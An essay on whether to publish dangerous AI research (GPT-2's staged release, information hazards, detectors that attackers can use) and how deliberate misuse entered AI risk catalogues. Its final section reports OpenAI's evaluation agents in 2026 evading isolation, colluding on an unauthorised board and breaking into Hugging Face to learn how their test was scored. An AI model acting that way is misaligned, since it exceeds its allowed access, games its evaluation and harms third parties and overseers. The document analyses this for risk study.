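Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare whether publication helps attackers or defenders more in several fields. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and the repair removes it completely. Flaws are also easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make, so an attacker might well find one without help. Publishing a flaw after warning the software's maker therefore tends to help defenders.

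The case for publishing a virus study depends heavily on whether doctors can prevent or treat infection. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that no vaccine existed for HIV. If researchers could develop a treatment in a reasonable time, that would count in favour of publication.

Who holds an AI model matters a great deal, because a company's precautions don't cover copies on other people's computers. Simple methods, such as reversing the sign in a scoring formula, are hardly secret, so a paper about them gives little to attackers, or to defenders who had already thought of them.

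The premises also have to work together. Publication may increase the number of people able to attack, but reduce the number of victims they can reach. If all attackers are equally dangerous, it lowers the overall risk when

(attackers after ÷ attackers before) × (exposed victims after ÷ exposed victims before) < 1

Suppose that 60 gangs would have found a software bug anyway, that publication raises the number to 100, and that a patch protects 90% of computers. Publication then cuts the risk to about 0.17 of its original level (100/60 × 0.1). Now suppose that two groups could have made a dangerous virus unaided, that publishing a paper raises the number to ten, and that the defences it inspires protect 20% of people. Publication then quadruples the risk (10/2 × 0.8 = 4). The numbers are invented, but the examples show that a few more attackers can outweigh a real improvement in defence.

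In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that the only simple and completely effective remedy was to give up master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the two professions had different habits of disclosure because they had to fix different kinds of problems. A software company can send every customer a patch, but somebody has to change the locks in each building. AI models that people have already downloaded are more like locks, because the developer can't fix every copy remotely.

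Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. Publishing detailed work on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to build bombs that could destroy each other's cities. It would have hardly helped defence, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

### Why AI research may favour attackers

Brundage and colleagues had expected people to be harder to protect than machines. Shevlane and Dafoe give the reason that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used software to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that a software update can't remove. Researchers can warn the public, but people who take the warning seriously may also stop trusting genuine calls.

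Detection tools only partly protect against misuse. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and released it partly because it was also good at recognising machine-written articles. But when they used the detector to filter Grover's own output, the articles that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger could use a published detector to filter articles in the same way. Detecting fake voices might also require a telephone company to monitor everybody's calls.

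Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it themselves. Within this group, a new scientific insight is most useful to experts who had narrowly missed it, code helps less skilled attackers, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. Researchers can therefore make misuse harder by publishing a paper without the model, though other people may soon recreate the missing parts.

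Researchers often defend publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can use the others as its excuse. This is sensible advice for a conference that sets rules for everybody, but it is less useful to a laboratory that knows its rival will publish next month, because withholding the result would delay its release by only a month.

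They tentatively expect publication to reduce security in a "significant fraction" of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security, but they measured neither. They also left out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and economic growth. Their argument shows that AI researchers can't assume publication will make people safer, but not that researchers should usually withhold their work.

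### Ideas, data and attention

Withholding code or data may not be enough. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes dangerous data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from dangerous ideas, which can help a capable person even without the details. For example, knowing that an atomic bomb was possible helped anyone who wanted to build one. The researchers who used drug-discovery software to search for poisons could have kept every molecule secret, but a chemist with similar software would still have learned something from the idea.

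Bostrom also describes "attention hazards", in which people cause harm by drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has many options and doesn't know which would work best, so experts who discuss their country's worst weaknesses may do much of the search for him. This argument is awkward for anyone compiling a catalogue of misuse, because the better the catalogue identifies serious dangers, the more an attacker can learn from it. Defenders learn from it too, and some may need the information more than attackers do.

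Secrecy can attract attention too. *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An enemy who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom doesn't infer that people should publish everything, since they can also avoid having anything to hide by not doing certain research. But he thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may be much larger than the harm.

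### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI ran the best-known experiment in withholding an AI model, its language model GPT-2. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and was trained to predict the next word on eight million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs about almost anything, though it needed a few attempts and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the training data and the training code.

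OpenAI was worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. These fears closely resemble the 2018 forecasts because three of the announcement's seven authors, Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2018 report. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

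The term was a poor fit because no patch could stop people from believing what they read. Aaron Gokaslan, who reproduced GPT-2 with a fellow student at Brown University, pointed out to Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in computer security often last about a month, while OpenAI was taking several months.

Gokaslan and his colleague published their version of GPT-2 to show that withholding the original was futile. A student in Munich also built a copy, but decided against releasing it after talking to other researchers. By August OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. So the delay did not stop competent researchers from reproducing GPT-2, though it may have kept the model from people who could only download a finished copy.

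Critics also disliked how OpenAI had presented its decision. EFF, an American digital rights group, left open whether the company was right to withhold the model, but objected that it had hinted at danger without enough evidence. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed accusations that the company wanted publicity. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released a language model later that year, he argued that such models were dangerous and should be open so that researchers could study the threat. Either argument could be right, but the second depends on researchers finding a defence.

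OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, an older tool for faking media, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people relied on social media for the truth more than ever.

In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing a version with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside institutions studied the larger versions. One group trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

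Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's news stories. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version with 774 million weights and 6.07 for the version with 355 million. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model, since a slightly less convincing one was already public. This is reasonable for a single release, but a company that repeats the argument could end up releasing a model that nobody would have released at the start, even if each model is only a little more dangerous than the last.

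OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how researchers monitored public forums where people had organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. Some users discussed misusing the model, but they seemed to lack the skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers attributed the interest to press coverage of the launch, which suggests that the announcement itself created a small attention hazard.

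The delay may have worked, but perhaps GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, in which case OpenAI could have released it in February with little harm. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The nine months produced useful research, including a detector that recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI thought this too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. It published the detector while conceding that this would help some people evade it.

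### Access through an interface

From 2020 OpenAI sold access to its next model, GPT-3, through an online interface and kept the weights to itself. This was the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described. OpenAI could still change GPT-3 for everyone at once, which it could not do with GPT-2 because people had downloaded it.

An interface can also make misuse easier, because customers don't have to install or understand the model. Solaiman and colleagues had expected somebody to build a public interface for producing text in bulk, and compared the danger with that of an app that let unskilled people make deepfakes. The company has to recognise misuse to stop it, which is hard when a fraudulent email looks like an ordinary business letter.

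Keeping the weights secret also requires good security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to release the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That paper estimates that substantial research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

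In 2026, companies still follow both approaches. Some publish the weights of highly capable models. Any testing of how an attacker might alter those weights has to happen before release, as it did with gpt-oss.

Some developers of models with the strongest hacking abilities now give the public a version that refuses advanced requests and reserve the full abilities for a small group of approved users. This combines central access with sharing among trusted groups. It also fits the security analogy better than GPT-2 did, because defenders can repair software flaws. If they get the model first, they can find and fix many flaws before attackers have anything comparable.

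How well this works depends on timing. Suppose defenders need ten months to find and patch most of the important flaws, and someone releases an equally capable open model after six. Attackers would then have four months to exploit the remaining flaws. The approved group also has to include the right people. A large bank is more likely to get early access than the volunteers who maintain a small piece of software the bank depends on.

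### Safety as an excuse for secrecy

A company that withholds a model for safety reasons also keeps it from competitors, and can make money by selling access to it. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues warned that companies might cite misuse when their real motive was commercial advantage, and asked anyone who restricted publication to explain why publicly so that outsiders could judge their reasons.

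Bostrom is wary of secrecy too, although he takes the risks of dangerous information seriously. He points out that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people with access to secrets use it to advance their careers and come to see publication as a threat to national security. This doesn't show that a particular company is insincere, since its motives may be mixed and a decision that earns it money can still protect people.

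Giving public reasons for withholding research helps less than Brundage and colleagues seem to have hoped, because a company can't always prove that a method is dangerous without revealing it. EFF's objection that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without enough support illustrates this difficulty. A company could explain the general danger and publish its testing methods, but outsiders would still have to trust the results it reported.

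Independent inspection would be a better safeguard. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. When the company chooses, researchers may fear being excluded next time if they publish something unflattering. A board could remove that fear and admit people who would look for harms the company hadn't considered. It would need authority over access, because otherwise the company could overrule it and keep critics out.

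Pistono and Yampolskiy condemned closed software because they worried that a malevolent project might hide behind trade secrets. Inspectors could also reduce this worry, since they could examine a company's work without making it available to criminals. Inspection matters more as companies reserve dangerous abilities for themselves and a few partners, because withholding a model from the public does not stop the company from misusing it. Brundage and colleagues recognised that central access might increase misuse by the organisations that provide it, whether by a rogue employee or with management's approval.

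## How intentional misuse entered lists of AI risk

The dispute over publication matters only if misuse is a danger worth planning for. In 2015 most lists of AI risk hardly mentioned it.

That July Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on threats to human survival, posted a map of ways AI could wipe out humanity. He sorted them by how far the AI had developed: before it began improving itself, while it was escaping human control, and after it had taken over the world. IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, published the accompanying essay. In it Turchin explains three of his ideas at length, none of which requires a person who wants to do harm. He asks whether an AI would acquire bad goals before it started to improve itself, whether it might halt once it had finished its tasks, and whether it might come to doubt that it exists.

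Turchin took most of his entries from earlier writers, including Bostrom. According to *Malignant AI failure mode*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom describes three ways a project to build a superintelligence could end in existential catastrophe. The AI might fulfil its goals in a way its programmers never wanted, turn much of the universe into equipment for its own purposes, or mistreat minds inside its computations. The programmers could be well-meaning in all three cases.

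Pistono and Yampolskiy quoted six entries from Turchin's map in their paper on malevolent AI. None of the six mentions a malicious person, though such entries would have been relevant to the paper. One describes an AI with "goals which include causing suffering", and a person might have given it those goals.

Turchin later turned the 2015 map into a paper with Denkenberger, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which allows a better estimate of the share of scenarios involving deliberate harm. Of the 26 example scenarios in its table, four, or 15%, appear in the two columns for people who intend harm: AI in dangerous biotechnology, swarms of killer drones, a doomsday weapon for blackmail, and an "Evil AI" that obeys malevolent humans. The table lists self-improving ransomware under the AI's own errors, though somebody presumably wrote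 it to extort money. Counting it would raise the share to 19%. The share in the 2015 map was probably smaller, perhaps a tenth, since Turchin and Denkenberger describe the use of AI by bioterrorists as new or underexplored.

Two other lists left out deliberate harm by design. Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk covers machines that act in ways their creators did not intend. Yampolskiy published the taxonomy in which he ranked malevolent design first in the same year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, sets out five research problems, all about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a wrong objective, a careless learning process or some other error in building the system.

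### Why accidents came first

The best reason to concentrate on accidents was that a superintelligence nobody can control is dangerous whatever its makers intend. On this view, researchers should first work out how to control such a machine and worry about its owner's motives afterwards.

This is persuasive if control is likely to fail, but much less so if it is likely to succeed. Suppose that disaster follows whenever control fails, and also whenever control succeeds but the builder is malicious. If f is the chance that control fails and m is the chance that the builder is malicious, then

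P(disaster) = f + (1 − f) × m

If m is 5%, a figure invented for illustration, and f is 90%, malice adds half a percentage point, for a total of 90.5%. If better techniques cut f to 10%, malice adds 4.5 points, nearly a third of the 14.5% total. Misuse therefore becomes a larger share of the remaining risk as work on preventing accidents succeeds.

The argument also barely covers weaker systems, which do more or less what people tell them. Turchin and Denkenberger think methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work for narrow AI, because it depends mainly on humans.

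There were also practical reasons for leaving out misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* strongly supports work on security and policy, but leaves both aside to discuss accidents. That division of labour was reasonable as long as others were working on security and policy. The field was also tiny. In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker estimated that about 100 people in the world worked on AI safety full time, and that only about a dozen had formal training in a relevant subject such as computer science, cybersecurity or ethics. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes how much of their thinking concerned alignment. People who spend their days on how a machine's goals can go wrong will naturally list mostly failures of that kind.

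### Four routes in

Intentional misuse entered lists of AI risk partly through arms control. Campaigners against autonomous weapons already objected to machines that worked properly, and Yampolskiy cited the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in his 2015 discussion of AI that is dangerous on purpose. Paul Scharre and Gregory Allen, who co-wrote the 2018 report, came from the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington. Scharre had already written about how an enemy might subvert autonomous weapons.

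The idea of an adversary came from computer security, where specialists ask what an intelligent opponent would do to make a part fail, whereas engineers who guard against accidents ask how often it will fail. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker applied this idea to AI safety, arguing that a safety mechanism is not functional if it cannot resist malevolent people. They compared a researcher who studies malevolent AI to a doctor who studies how diseases spread. Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame, who had trained software to slip malicious programs past AI-based detectors, were among the 2018 report's authors.

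GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an early statement from the project that became the foundation Open Philanthropy, records that Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers. This was about five times the combined annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main groups in the field, which had about $1 million each.

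In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy listed misuse alongside accidents as a class of risk in the foundation's case for funding work on AI. He worried about powerful technology in the hands of authoritarians or terrorists. This was almost two years before the 2018 report, and one of the report's leading authors, Helen Toner, worked at Open Philanthropy. Brundage and colleagues note that people had also raised the malicious use of AI at a congressional hearing, at a workshop organised by the White House and in a report from the Department of Homeland Security.

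Finally, the technology improved. Over about five years, the best image-recognition systems went from labelling around 70% of pictures correctly to 98%, compared with 95% for people, and software began to produce fake faces that were hard to tell from photographs. Brundage and colleagues point out that a machine that can recognise a face and find its way through a building has much of what an autonomous weapon needs. By 2018, writers discussing misuse could point to programs that anyone could download, whereas in 2015 they had to imagine a superintelligence or a robot army.

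The improvement in the technology probably mattered most, since it gave the other groups something to discuss. But nobody can separate the four influences with much confidence, because a list of authors shows which professions took part without showing which of them changed anyone's mind.

### A phrase that came back

A few links between the documents are visible in the texts themselves. In 2015 Yampolskiy predicted off-the-shelf AI with a "just add goals" architecture, which would make it easier for people to order an AI to do harm. The 2016 paper changed the phrase to "just add your own goals", and the 2018 conclusion warns of powerful systems with that property. Like the conclusion of the 2016 paper, the same passage says that the damage depends on whose bidding the systems are doing.

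Two borrowed phrases in one passage are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since Yampolskiy co-wrote the report. He or someone who knew his work must have helped write the passage.

The borrowed phrases don't prove that Yampolskiy's papers led to the report by Brundage and colleagues. The report lists its authors in order of contribution, and Yampolskiy is 25th of 26. The phrases also come from a passage about the distant future, while the report's forecasts cover five years. Its chapters on phishing, drones and surveillance could have been the same if he had never written about malevolent machines.

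The Future of Life Institute hosted the 2015 letter and helped to fund both of Yampolskiy's papers and the 2018 report, but I doubt that it planned to promote work on misuse. Yampolskiy's grant was for the "Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence", so the institute seems to have funded work on safety that came to include malevolence. It also had $10 million to give to a field of about 100 people, so a great many papers would acknowledge its support.

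A 2017 paper by Charisi and colleagues has a section on deliberately unethical AI that cites the 2016 paper. Yampolskiy co-wrote both, so the citation is weak evidence of early independent uptake.

### The four documents side by side

| | 2015 open letter | Yampolskiy (2015) | Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) | Brundage and colleagues (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Armies first, then dictators, warlords and terrorists | Anyone with access, from a military to a janitor | Eleven kinds, from militaries to doomsday cults | Criminals, terrorists and governments |
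| Where the malice lies | In the people who use the weapon | In the design, or in tampering after release | In the designer, and sometimes in the machine | In the attacker |
| Time horizon | "Years, not decades" | None given | None given | About five years |
| Worst harm | A global arms race and massacres | Robots that kill everyone in sight, or wars between AIs | Something worse than the destruction of the planet | Mass attacks and the loss of free public debate |
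| Remedy | A ban | Making malevolent AI a crime | An oversight board, open code and more research | Cooperation, caution about publishing and more research |

The remedies depend largely on the actors. A ban suits the letter's concern, a single product that a limited number of governments might buy. It wouldn't work against phishing, since no government can ban the ability to write a convincing email. A criminal law against malevolent AI depends on the police being able to find a guilty designer, and it would do little to deter a doomsday cult whose members expect to die.

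The documents also don't form a steady progression. The letter came first, but it is closer to the 2018 report than to either of Yampolskiy's papers, because both the letter and the report treat AI as a tool and the danger as near-term. Yampolskiy kept the older field's interest in superintelligence but wrote about malicious designers instead of careless ones. The 2018 report discusses superintelligence mainly in its conclusion.

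### Crime and catastrophe in 2018

Two other lists from 2018 show how broadly writers had come to apply the idea of misuse. Turchin and Denkenberger considered only events that would end civilisation or the human species. They sorted these by how powerful the AI was and who was responsible, since that indicates whom to stop. Their category of "human terror" covers hackers, states that build AI weapons and members of doomsday cults. They also distinguished people who misuse a weak AI from malevolent people who own a strong, obedient one, which is possible only if someone has solved the control problem.

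Thomas King and three colleagues at Oxford surveyed ordinary crimes that AI might make easier, such as fraud, market manipulation, drug trafficking and harassment. They relied partly on published experiments, including tests of automated fraud against social media users and of software that manipulated a simulated market. They also pointed out that criminal liability usually requires intent, but a trading program might learn to manipulate prices without its owner wanting it to.

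Neither list would have been much use to the other's readers, since a fraud squad doesn't need to consider alien AI and someone worried about extinction can ignore fake share orders. "Misuse" had become a heading for both, which helps to explain why later writers could agree that misuse belonged in a list of AI risks but disagree about what it was.

### Harm with nobody to blame

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a February 2019 essay for the website Lawfare, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out structural causes, meaning the ways technology changes people's situations and incentives. Dafoe had been a main author of the 2018 report, which set aside harms that arise between people who mean no harm.

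They pointed out that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where somebody either made a mistake or acted maliciously. The usual remedies are then better engineering or giving fewer malicious people access. But if AI became good enough at analysing sensor data to find another country's hidden nuclear missiles, that country would have reason to fear losing them in a first strike, and so to fire sooner in a crisis. This would be true even if the software worked perfectly and its owner had no wish to attack.

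Races between companies work in a similar way. In an invented example, two companies can each test a model thoroughly or release it early. If both test, each gains 3. If only one tests, it gains 1 and its rival gains 4. If neither tests, each gains 2. Each company gains more by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and end up with 2 instead of 3, even though neither has made an error or wished anyone ill. Overfishing follows the same pattern.

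Turchin and Denkenberger had already recognized part of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's point. They included a column for harm from many interacting agents and another for "rational" risk-takers, such as company owners who put profit before safety. The central difference is that Turchin and Denkenberger thought most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate on it.

Turchin and Denkenberger's own example somewhat weakens their argument. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian. They first use the case to illustrate human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road. A few paragraphs later they say the car's ability to recognise pedestrians clearly needed improvement, and that such accidents usually involve weak regulation and short-sighted managers. If the same two people can pick different main contributors for one accident, a list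 that requires a single main contributor will depend heavily on who fills it in.

A weakness of the structural objection is that nearly everything has structural causes. Poverty contributes to burglary, but the police still need to know who committed it. Intent still helps in deciding whom to arrest, whose account to close and whom to keep away from a dangerous model, but it is a poor way to judge whether a list of risks is complete.

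Later lists mostly kept the older categories and added structure. The 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues has four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, by Dai and Kokotajlo, includes research tools that make weapons of mass destruction much cheaper, and a world in which many powerful actors have both the means and the incentive to devastate civilisation. Such devastation would be deliberate, but the danger listed is the tools and the incentives. The categories have also become less distinct. A study of AI misuse by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, includes cascading infrastructure failures and unrest over lost jobs, neither of which needs a malicious person.

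*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a 2022 list of unsolved technical problems by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The newer list also covers the wider setting in which people use a system, including cyberattacks that AI makes worse. Deliberate harm is now an established part of such catalogues and accounts for about 16% of the entries in MIT's Repository.

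### The break-in at Hugging Face

Yampolskiy had listed attacks by an AI acting for itself, such as an attempt to take over the world, and so had Turchin and Denkenberger. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) made a less dramatic prediction, that AI systems would find and exploit weaknesses in social, economic and political systems. He added that he was not "assuming evil intent", since a system would need only a goal and an available loophole.

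OpenAI's own AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI reached this conclusion on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking abilities, but no person had ordered them to attack a real company.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers.

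By the definitions used here this was an accident, since neither the designers nor the users intended the harm. It was presumably a case of misalignment as well. Yet "accident" is an odd word for hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company. The older lists don't do much better:

- Under the 2018 definition the attack wasn't malicious use, because no individual or organisation set out to undermine Hugging Face's security.
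- Yampolskiy's "independently" column is the closest match, but he meant it for systems that modify themselves, and these agents didn't need to.
- Turchin and Denkenberger's column for non-aligned AI fits the cause, though their examples in it are about human extinction.
- MIT's scheme copes best, since it allows an AI system to be the one that acts intentionally.

In 2016, characters in a video game designed superweapons that nobody had authorised. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker included this harmless version of the problem in their list of AI failures, which excluded failures with intentional causes. That classification seems reasonable for a game, but the more competently a system pursues an aim nobody gave it, the less its behaviour looks like a failure to the people it affects.

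If an OpenAI employee had told the agents to attack, the case would have been misuse, and the police could have arrested someone. Hugging Face would have needed much the same defences, because a stolen password works equally well for a criminal and for an agent trying to find out its score. OpenAI's response would have been different, because it could have dismissed the employee. To prevent a repeat of what actually happened, it has to change how it trains and confines its agents. A structural account would also have to consider whether competition had left too little time to check that the agents were isolated. The attack alone can't settle that, because isolation can fail for other reasons.
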